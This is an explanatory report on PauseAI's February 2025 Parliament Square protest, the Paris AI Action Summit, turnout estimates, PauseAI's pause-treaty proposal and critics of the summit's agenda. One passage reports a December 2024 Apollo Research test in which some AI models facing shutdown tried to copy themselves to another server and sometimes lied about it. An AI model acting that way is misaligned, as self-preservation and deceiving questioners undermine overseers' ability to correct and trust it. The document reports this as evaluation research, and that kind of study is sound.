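# PauseAI's London protest before the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

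## The Paris summit and the protest in Parliament Square

On Sunday 9 February 2025, around 20 members of PauseAI, an international volunteer campaign, gathered in Parliament Square, London, to call for a temporary halt to the development of advanced AI systems. The AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies, was to open in Paris the next day, and PauseAI wanted delegates to agree on a treaty for such a halt. Joseph Miller, who led PauseAI UK, co-hosted the protest.

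The main account of the protest is Valentine Jones's short report *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, which appeared the following Friday in the Westminster Extra, a local newspaper. It includes the size of the crowd, the demand for a treaty and some remarks by Miller, but omits the start time, a list of speakers, the name of Miller's co-host and any reaction from a minister or an MP. In 2026, Miller also explained why so few people had come.

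### PauseAI and the summits

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. Its members want governments to stop companies from training AI systems more powerful than the best existing ones until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under human control. Training means using computers to produce a model from large amounts of data. "AI safety", the phrase on most of the group's material, means work to prevent serious harm from AI. The protesters are most concerned about catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control. In February 2025 PauseAI UK was still a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its costs.

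The British campaign began in 2023 with two people, Miller and Alistair Stewart, who set up a table and a banner outside the offices of Google DeepMind, the AI company in King's Cross, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Stewart had organised the event. "I showed up," Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stated that advanced AI carries serious risks. The second was in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France and India co-chaired the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. techUK, the British technology trade body, gave the expected attendance in its bulletin *AI Action Summit* (2025) as nearly a hundred countries and more than a thousand participants from business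 and civil society. The Bletchley Park meeting had been called an "AI Safety Summit". In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS described a move away from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", by which it meant the adoption of AI.

PauseAI had timed its protests to AI summits from the start. Its supporters demonstrated in several countries on 21 October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, advertised another PauseAI protest at Bletchley Park for the opening day. The next international round came on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries that day. PauseAI had also used Parliament Square as its London venue in an earlier round.

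### The other protests in the round

PauseAI's web page *Next International Protest* announced demonstrations in 18 places, including London, for 7 to 11 February 2025. Twelve of the places were in Europe, including three in Norway. The others were New York, Melbourne, Victoria in Canada, and the capitals of Chad and the two Congos. The list covered 16 countries, three more than in May 2024.

However, the list covered planned protests, so it is a poor guide to how many took place. Details for Zürich and Milan were still to come. A single entry could also cover several events. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* was one of three sign-up pages, for protests on the Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. Only the Sunday gathering is on record for London.

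Not every listed event was a conventional demonstration, and the arrangements in Victoria, Berlin and Copenhagen were suited to small groups. In Victoria the organisers offered an "Info and Solidarity Session" by a fountain, and PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* promised brochures, pizza and sign-making materials. The Berlin event had one named host, Henrik Jacobsen. In Copenhagen, which was holding its second PauseAI protest, the organiser promised to bring a printed sign for everyone who replied and to take the group to a restaurant afterwards.

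Attendance figures are scarce. In Paris, Africanews reported "a small group of protesters" in the Place de la Bastille on Monday 10 February, the summit's first day, but gave no number. Maxime Fournes, whom the outlet called the head of the collective, argued there for an international treaty that he thought the United States and China should sign. Fournes later became chief executive of PauseAI Global. The same report covers a demonstration by Beyond Fossil Fuels, a climate campaign, with black heart-shaped balloons and a banner about fossil fuels. A reader could mistake the two protests for one, but they had different organisers and aims.

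The sign-up page for the Melbourne protest, PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)*, now carries the label "13 Went", which appears to count registrations rather than attendees. According to Swan's *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (2025), the organisers said the day before the protest that a dozen supporters had registered and that they hoped for more. Similarly, the page for a June 2025 training conference, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), has the label "96 Went", while Miller put the number of volunteers at around 60. Attendance in Melbourne could therefore have been lower than 13, or higher if passers-by joined in.

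Miller has said that London consistently has the largest AI protests of any city. The February 2025 figures are compatible with that but are weak evidence for it, because no count exists for New York, Berlin, Brussels or most of the other places.

### Why about 20 people came

Miller gave his explanation in 2026, in reply to a commenter who had noticed the low turnout in February 2025. He called it "a genuine anomaly" and wrote that he had been busy at the time and had put far less work into organising this protest than into others. In his experience, turnout always depends strongly on the work put into organising.

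This is plausible, because Miller largely ran PauseAI UK alone until around the spring of 2025, when he began to spend most of his time on it. A protest that depended on him would have suffered when he had other things to do. The larger protests later also had help that nobody has reported for February 2025. The June 2025 protest closed a two-day conference, so dozens of committed volunteers were already in London, some of them from abroad. Miller has described this as a deliberate method, because people sign up for a conference or a talk more readily than for a protest, and the organisers can then direct them to both. In February 2026, PauseAI shared the work with a second organisation.

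Still, Miller had a reason to prefer this account. He was raising money for PauseAI UK on the strength of its growth, and donors could disregard a low turnout if it was an anomaly. The press figures also make February 2025 look less unusual than he suggested. In May 2024 Gordon found "20 or so" protesters outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the same number Valentine Jones gave for Parliament Square nine months later. The organisers' own count for May 2024 seems to have been higher, since the commenter saw February 2025 as a drop on Miller's attendance chart. But it cannot have been much higher, because Miller said no PauseAI UK protest before the spring of 2025 had reached 50 people.

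In the press release for the February 2026 march, PauseAI (2026) quoted him as saying, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." Either way, this is incorrect, because the protest in Parliament Square was no bigger than the one before it.

### How the organisers count, and what happened next

Miller has explained that PauseAI UK's figures are rough estimates of the largest number of people present at any one time. They leave out people who came late or left early, so a count of everyone who took part would be higher. The distinction matters much more for a march than for a protest of 20 people in a square.

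In June 2025 PauseAI staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's offices. The campaigners said Google had broken promises it made at the Seoul summit. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* described the event but gave no turnout. The commenter on Miller's figures remembered more than 100 sign-ups and about 75 people attending. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, put the crowd at "just a few dozen".

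The march of 28 February 2026 went through King's Cross past the offices of several AI companies. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned mainly with the harm that AI does already. Estimates of its size range remarkably widely:

- about 100 at the opening rally, according to Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a Spectator column that appears to describe this march;
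- about 300 at the peak, the figure in Transformer and close to the "more than 300" in PauseAI's press release;
- 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly, by Pull the Plug's count;
- "thousands", in the recollection of a volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026).

The first three can all be right, because they measure different things. The fourth is an outlier and deserves little weight. Miller himself called the figure of 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once from any point on the route.

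### The claim that attendance doubles every seven months

Miller derived a growth rate from this handful of protests. He wrote in 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling approximately every seven months, and he described the growth as "(very) roughly exponential". The Parliament Square protest is one of the few data points, and the estimated rate changes a good deal depending on how one treats that protest.

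To calculate the doubling time, divide the months between two protests by the number of times attendance doubled, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two crowd sizes. Attendance grew from 20 people in February 2025 to 300 in February 2026, a fifteenfold increase, or 3.9 doublings. The protests were 12.6 months apart, so attendance doubled about every 3.2 months. Other pairs of protests give other rates.

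| From | To | Months | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (February 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 (February 2025) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | 12.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 (May 2024) | 300 (February 2026) | 21.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 (May 2024) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | 21.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 75 (June 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
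| 75 (June 2025) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The figure of 150 comes from the commenter's main objection, which was that only about half of the 300 marchers in February 2026 had come to ask for a pause, so the other half should not count towards PauseAI's growth. The commenter based this on Miller's statement that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers. The commenter's figures for people demanding a pause were 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years. On average, that is a doubling about every ten months, but most of the increase came in the last step.

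Miller replied that the comments were "basically valid" and that he had not meant readers to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He meant the chart to show that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up. He still thought the figure of 150 was somewhat too low, because PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both groups.

A doubling time of seven months roughly fits two of the three later protests. Starting from 20 people in May 2024, it would give crowds of about 48 in February 2025, 76 at the end of June 2025 and 168 in February 2026. The June figure matches the commenter's memory of attendance at the mock trial, and the February 2026 figure is close to PauseAI's share of the march. The Parliament Square protest in February 2025 drew 20 people, well below the projected 48.

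A different explanation fits the same figures equally well. Attendance may not have grown at all between May 2024 and February 2025, and its later rise may have come from PauseAI UK gaining a nearly full-time organiser, then a conference, then a partner. Miller's remark about effort supports this explanation. If turnout depends on the work put in, its rise may reflect the organisation's capacity as much as public concern, and it would level off once the staff stopped growing. Four or five attendance figures, most of them known only to the nearest few dozen, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

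Later events have not settled the matter. On 21 November 2026 PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put the number of marchers at "hundreds". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), published on a small trade site, gave around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. If turnout had doubled every seven months from 300 in February, about 710 people would have marched, which is consistent with "hundreds" and not far from 1,000.

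The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because sign-ups jumped suddenly in between, and that jump is hard to read as part of a smooth curve. In September 2026 Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told the paper that growth had been fairly steady for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

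### Press coverage

The Parliament Square protest received very little attention, and the only news article known to describe it is a report in the Westminster Extra. The report has eleven short paragraphs, including a link to PauseAI's website and two paragraphs about the first protest in 2023, and it quotes only Miller. It says that a leaked draft contained little on safety and that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had not gone to Paris. It appeared three days after the summit closed but does not mention that Britain had declined to sign the closing statement.

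The Melbourne protest got more press coverage, though its crowd was probably smaller. David Swan, the technology editor of The Age, one of Australia's main newspapers, previewed it at some length, interviewing Meindertsma and quoting two local supporters. The summit drew the international press's attention to Paris, and the coverage included a few lines about the gathering at the Bastille.

A London protest of about the same size drew a TIME reporter in May 2024, so size alone does not explain the difference in press coverage. The reporter spoke to three protesters and set their fears beside the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that people were exploiting fear of the technology. That protest took place on a Monday, outside the ministry responsible for AI, and the reporter could present it as part of a movement in thirteen countries. The February 2025 protest was also part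 of an international story, with a longer list of places, but journalists who cover AI had the Paris summit to report on. Miller's lack of time to contact newspapers may also have mattered. Both explanations are guesses.

Larger outlets covered the protests as the crowds grew. Miller named MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among those that covered the march of February 2026, and the Spectator published a column mocking it.

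## The protesters' criticism of the summit and their demands

PauseAI protested at summits because it thought that only a meeting of governments could bring about a pause. In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, written before the Paris meeting, it argued that AI capabilities are improving fast and nobody is ready for the consequences. It said that AI companies are in a race, so a company that slows down to work on safety loses ground to its rivals. Governments could make them all stop, but countries are racing each other too. PauseAI concluded that a pause requires an international treaty, which states have to meet to negotiate.

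The protesters' argument was mostly about the race to develop AI. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* (2025) explained that the whole world suffers the consequences of neglecting safety, while the benefits of going faster are local. Even a company head who fears extinction has a reason to carry on, because if they stopped alone, someone less careful would continue. The protesters could therefore cite the heads of AI companies in support of restraining those companies. PauseAI's petition *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!* listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, among those who had stated that AI could lead to human extinction. Joep Meindertsma told Swan that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most cited AI researchers, had all given that warning.

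Meindertsma wanted governments to take seriously even a "small chance" of disaster in the near future, though he did not say that disaster was certain. PauseAI's undated *FAQ* accepted that current models were not an existential threat. It gave a median estimate, among AI researchers in general, of a 5 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, which is a high risk if everyone could die. On timing, PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should plan for the earliest date it could fall.

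In Parliament Square, Joseph Miller made a criticism that does not depend on the risk of extinction. "Governments are racing ahead with no consent from society," he told Valentine Jones. Protesters elsewhere also had more immediate worries. PauseAI's sign-up page for Stockholm, *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, listed deepfakes, discrimination against minorities and help for terrorists as present dangers, and PauseAI NYC added autonomous weapons and environmental damage.

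### How safety lost its place

PauseAI's first aim was to persuade any government to hold a summit on AI safety. Britain announced the Bletchley Park meeting five weeks after the group's first protest. PauseAI noted this proudly, though the timing did not show that the protest had any influence. Its members saw the Paris programme as the loss of the safety summit they had only just won.

The protesters first pointed to the change of name from "Safety" to "Action", which CSIS also thought made the shift clear. But the name alone is fairly weak evidence. CSIS calls the second meeting, in May 2024, the "AI Seoul Summit", so the word "safety" was already missing from the name when safety was still the main topic.

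The agenda is better evidence that the summit gave safety little attention. PauseAI listed the summit's five themes: AI for the public good, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international governance. The group had heard that safety would be one of the five tracks, but on this list it could be at most part of the trust theme. PauseAI complained that the organisers had given safety "very little time", without saying how many hours. It also objected that the summit was led by Anne Bouverot, who had dismissed "alarmist discourse" about AI.

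The strongest evidence concerns promises that were due by the Paris summit. In Seoul, 16 companies had undertaken to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will recognise a dangerous model and what it will do about it. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the companies had promised these in time for Paris, but that the summit programme included no follow-up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about 100 scientists, was discussed in a back room.

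All three writers wanted more attention to safety, and both commentaries appeared after the summit. But the writers agree about what was on the programme, which is a matter of fact rather than opinion. Their accounts also show that work on the frameworks continued outside the main programme. The British AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already planned a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 for the companies that signed in Seoul. In Paris, however, the frameworks did not get the attention of heads of government.

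In its announcement, PauseAI's Melbourne group claimed that the summit's organisers had "succumbed to lobbying pressures". It offered no support for this claim, which goes further than the evidence above allows. Nobody reported the London protesters saying the same.

### The leaked draft

Journalists had seen drafts of the closing statement well before the protest. On 13 December 2024, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described one that the regulatory news service MLex had seen. According to that draft, there would be an international consensus on governing AI. Hersey also expected a new global forum with contributions from the network of national AI safety institutes.

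In the week before the summit, the news site Transformer published the leak that mattered in February. Hashim (2025), in *Leaked draft*, reported on a version dated 30 January that several sources had given the site. The article, now headed *Leaked*, includes the full text and is the earliest traceable report of this version.

The draft had six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. It announced a platform for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The word "risks" occurred once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The draft did not mention losing control of AI systems or their use in making weapons. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe,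 and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The draft did not mention these thresholds. It commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments.

*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reports that an early draft included a commitment to "clear monitoring" of progress on those promises. By 30 January, the drafters had weakened this to merely noting the promises.

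The text was genuine. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent to delegations on 7 February, contains an almost identical version, described as the statement "to be adopted" in Paris. The drafters had replaced a sentence about discussions in other international forums, and the Council's copy has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI.

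Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that critics had called the draft vague and lacking in accountability. The best-known criticisms came from outside PauseAI. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes", and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a separate campaign group, called it a wasted opportunity. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was more positive about the energy observatory and the public interest platform, but also wanted stronger action on systemic risks. Writing about the London protest, Valentine Jones mentioned the leak in her own words and did not quote Miller on it, so his view of the draft is unknown.

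### What the protesters asked for

PauseAI made demands at three levels of ambition before the Paris summit. The most modest were in a petition to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, which the group opened on Change.org on 17 January 2025. PauseAI called for safety to be the summit's focus, and specifically requested more time for safety, at least one session on global treaties and regulations, and at least one on international bodies to enforce them. It also asked that delegates be able to share best practices. On 4 February, *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* (Vinje, 2025) directed the signatories to the protests.

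A copy of the petition page saved in May 2026 shows 1,141 signatures. The number when the summit opened is unknown. The total does not measure support for a pause, because none of the petition's requests mentions one. The idea appears only in the description of PauseAI at the end.

On its protest page, the group called for safety to be the focus of the whole summit. It wanted delegates to work on treaties to restrain the companies and to start planning the bodies that would enforce those treaties. The Stockholm organisers specified that these bodies should have "sufficient resources and authority". Again, a pause appeared only in the description of PauseAI's general aims.

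The London protesters called on the decision-makers meeting in Paris to agree an "AI Pause Treaty". Miller wanted the British government to show international leadership, and argued that it was well placed to do so because Britain's AI Safety Institute was the biggest in the world. Swan also reported the demand for a treaty before the Melbourne protest.

The French organisers could have added a session by changing the timetable. A pause treaty would have been much harder to achieve, because it would have required the United States and China to stop their own companies. PauseAI did not explain why it asked for different things in different places. It may have matched each request to its audience, since the organisers controlled the agenda and only governments could sign a treaty.

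### How the pause treaty would work

The version of the plan that certainly predates the protest is PauseAI (2024), dated 9 October 2024. The treaty would forbid the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
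- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

GPT-4's training hardware illustrates the second condition. By PauseAI's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. If each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second, together they would perform 10^25 operations in about 46 days.

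PauseAI included the third condition because better methods can make a small model dangerous, but it admits that capability is hard to predict before training. A regulator might not learn that a training run was forbidden until it had finished. A version labelled 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025) uses a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, instead of the comparison with GPT-4. That version refers to three past AI safety summits, so some of its wording may have been written after that date.

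Under PauseAI's plan, developers would need approval from an international agency before starting new training runs above a certain size, and again before releasing a model. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. PauseAI suggested a training threshold of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins, so the agency would license a very large number of ordinary models as well as police the giant ones. PauseAI correctly says that most future AI would remain legal, but much of it would need a permit.

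The pause would have no end date. Training could resume once there was broad agreement that developers knew how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. If the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend proved unsolvable, training would never resume. The 2024 text does not specify how the agency would vote. In 2026 PauseAI UK added that any sufficiently large group of countries should be able to veto the deployment of a superhuman system, so that states afraid of missing the benefits could bargain for a share.

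Checking compliance would depend on tracking chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for top-tier AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 per cent of modern AI chips, and Nvidia designs the most advanced. If governments controlled what these companies sold, they could find out who had enough chips for a forbidden training run.

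The 2024 proposal already listed most of the ways to check compliance. PauseAI discussed the weaknesses of these methods in *Building the Pause Button*, drawing on a research paper about verifying AI agreements.

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images of data centres | Camouflage and underground sites |
| Whistleblowers | Need access and willingness to speak |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Other heavy users can hide the pattern |
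| Customs records | Miss chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | Depends on privacy and banking laws |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers | Need the host country's consent |
| Tracking of chip locations | Owners can disable it or fake the data |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Owners can alter the built-in software |

More detailed proposals for enforcing a pause came after the protest, or at least cannot be dated before it. The 2025 page proposes that governments register existing chips and require built-in software that stops a chip from working beyond a set amount without a licence. In June 2025, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Meindertsma, proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that combined technical controls on chips with tracing and regulation. For a protest in Amsterdam that December, PauseAI (2025) demanded that ASML supply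 only customers who had bound themselves to a moratorium and accepted verification.

PauseAI UK now generally leaves treaty drafting to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a strict limit of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in PauseAI's 2024 plan.

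### Would rivals cheat or refuse?

States keep such an agreement when they value the future benefits of cooperation more than what they could gain by cheating now. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that this condition fails for AI because compliance cannot be verified and the states' dealings with each other would not continue indefinitely on the same terms. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might no longer have to fear retaliation.

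PauseAI accepts that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. It proposes deterring cheating through inspections and penalties. A large training run needs special buildings and immense amounts of electricity, so inspectors could find it before it finished. PauseAI would punish violators with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, perhaps with military force.

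This answer works well for the largest training runs in the near future, but it gets weaker over time. PauseAI itself cites an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, or grows sixteenfold in a decade, and better algorithms further reduce the computing power needed. The group therefore supports limits on hardware progress and on publishing some algorithms, though it concedes that software would be harder to control. These limits would make the measure much broader than a pause on a few giant models. The one-billion-parameter permit would be hard to enforce even now, because a model that small needs few chips.

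PauseAI's usual example of a country that might refuse to join a treaty is China. The group argues that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI, already regulates the technology strictly, and would want a treaty that reliably stopped its rivals too. But PauseAI has been inconsistent about what would happen if China stayed out. Its undated paper *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States alone could halt cutting-edge development at first, because China was "pretty far behind". Elsewhere the group warns that a national pause could let a worse actor get there first. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek just before the Paris summit made that warning more convincing than the claim about a US ban. MIRI has since made a better argument, that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud computing could restrain countries outside the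 agreement.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. PauseAI's safeguards against this are democratic control and its refusal to put all AI development in one organisation. PauseAI UK's 2026 plan weakens those safeguards, because the international agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. The proposed veto covers deployment, but PauseAI UK does not explain how countries would restrain the agency itself.

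### Could a two-day summit agree a treaty?

Delegates could not have negotiated all this in Paris on 10 and 11 February, and PauseAI's texts do not suggest they could. Before the summit, the group thought it "increasingly unlikely" that the event would lead to the regulation it wanted. The petition's request for sessions and the protest page's call for planning were requests to begin the work. Only the London demand, as Valentine Jones reported it, reads as though delegates might agree on the treaty that week.

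In the version labelled February 2025, PauseAI acknowledged that treaties usually take years and that single countries can block them. It proposed a faster process that would include both the United States and China and that no single state could veto. It also wanted every country to support the result. These aims conflict because a treaty does not normally bind a state that has not consented to it. Willing states could move quickly without the others, but the states that refused would normally not be bound.

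The precedents PauseAI cites show that states can agree to give up a technology. Its favourite is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. However, industry could develop substitutes, and no government expected the chemicals to decide a contest between great powers. The Biological Weapons Convention, also on PauseAI's list, is a closer parallel to AI but a less encouraging one. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. PauseAI's plan does at least start with verification.

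## The case for an agenda wider than safety

Defenders of the Paris agenda disagreed with each other almost as much as with the protesters. President Emmanuel Macron and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted the summit to include more countries and cover more subjects, and they wanted investment for France. Several academics welcomed the move away from extinction risk because they wanted governments to deal with harms they thought were being neglected. JD Vance, the US vice president, wanted governments to regulate less.

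### What the hosts wanted

Bouverot explained her plans in July 2024 on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the first two summits had done well at agreeing voluntary commitments, but people would now want concrete results. She also did not want AI to remain "a conversation for the happy few", and said countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had to be able to take part. She proposed to help them with computing power, data and practical training. She called this "public interest AI" and expected it to be the summit's main result.

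Her complaint was partly about who gets a say. Joseph Miller made a related complaint in Parliament Square, saying that governments were racing ahead without society's consent. The British hosts had capped the Bletchley Park meeting at 100 people from 30 countries, less than a tenth of the attendance in Paris. CSIS pointed out that the size of the Paris meeting made consensus much harder to reach.

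France also had its own interests. On 5 February 2025, five days before the opening, Bouverot told a committee of the French parliament that the summit had the clear economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), also covers two initiatives she was about to launch. One was a foundation for open databases and software, which the committee's chairman said would have €2.5 billion over five years. The other was a coalition to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact.

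The deputies asked her and the other witnesses about electricity, dockers' jobs, racial bias in facial recognition, images of child abuse and badly paid data workers in Kenya and Madagascar. Nobody asked about AI escaping human control. A summit devoted to extreme risks would have had little to offer these politicians, which is a good argument for the hosts' broader programme.

### Bouverot on the fear of AI

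PauseAI is the source of the charge that Bouverot dismissed "alarmist discourse", and it also says she compared concerns about AI safety with the Y2K computer scare. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser giving his personal views, did use the word "alarmists" at the February hearing, but Bouverot's own recorded statements are milder.

The longest is the March 2024 report of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which she chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission answered no to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" but said people must be vigilant. It compared some fears of AI with the old belief that the speed of trains would blind their passengers, though it acknowledged that railways had caused serious accidents. It called AI that could threaten humanity "still hypothetical" and said such AI could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. Even so, the commission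 wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks.

The commission also cited a survey in which 68 per cent of French people, 74 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Chinese people favoured a pause in AI development. It treated these figures as an example of the usual fear of new technologies. PauseAI could have read them as support for its main demand.

Later that month Bouverot told French parliamentarians that society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should avoid repeating this with AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). PauseAI also argues for acting early, but Bouverot was speaking mainly of social and environmental risks. On the podcast she objected to "safety" as a title because it made people focus on risks and kept them off "the front foot". She later told the French Tech Journal that "we need to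 do everything we can to mitigate the risks" (*Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*).

She was much more dismissive of the risk that AI could escape human control, saying shortly before the summit that there was no evidence at the time that it could. PauseAI was therefore right that she did not share its main fear, but its description left out her support for testing.

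### Is extinction likely enough to come first?

PauseAI and the hosts' commission agreed that current models were not an existential threat. But the protesters and the hosts disagreed about how much a government should do about a danger that had not yet appeared.

The commission based its case on the limits of AI in early 2024. No system could outperform people at every task. The commission also cited an experiment by the research organisation RAND and wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. Such evidence becomes outdated quickly because each new model has to be tested again.

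By the time of the summit there was some evidence on the other side. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on a fictional scenario in which models faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when questioned. The attempts failed and the setting was artificial. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought recent results meant that nobody could still dismiss loss of control as science fiction. He argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a possible grave harm before scientists agree on how likely it is. PauseAI reasoned the same way, saying that even a small chance of disaster was enough reason to act.

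The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, did not settle the question. Governments had set it up at Bletchley Park, and it came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It found that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI, but broadly agreed that current systems were not capable of causing this. Both sides could therefore cite the report, PauseAI for the disagreement and Bouverot for the agreement about current systems.

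Bouverot wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. This rule is sensible when mistakes can be corrected, and it keeps a summit from adopting one faction's forecast. But if the protesters are right about extinction, experts might not agree until it is too late to act. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, so better forecasts alone would not end it.

### Present harms and future ones

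Mark MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that existential risk had distracted governments from "real and urgent risks". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to reject them. He wanted them to address cyberattacks, disinformation, bias and the danger of amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He also wanted public institutes to test AI models for these dangers, rather than leave testing to the businesses that use the models.

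MacCarthy therefore did not oppose regulation, and his list overlaps with the protesters' fear of catastrophic misuse. He rejected only their fear of losing control of AI, which he called "far-fetched" without arguing that it was improbable. His evidence that concern about extreme risks was a distraction is also weak, because in one case that concern seems to have helped the work he wanted. He praised the British and American AI safety institutes, both founded around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, for testing leading models for the risks he cared about.

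In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the Paris statement's attention to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and above all the future of work. They thought a policy that puts workers first needs strong unions, competition law and incentives for AI that helps employees instead of replacing them, and that using safety as the framework for all regulation hindered such a policy. But they still considered the summit a missed opportunity because the democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI, and they were closer to the protesters than to Vance on the need for international rules.

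An unsigned article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called the Paris summit a success for turning from speculative long-term risks to jobs, consumer protection and the market's concentration in a few companies.

PauseAI did not ask governments to ignore such problems. Its Stockholm organisers listed deepfakes and discrimination among their concerns. But making safety the focus of the whole summit, as the group demanded on its protest page, would have left delegates less time to discuss work and culture.

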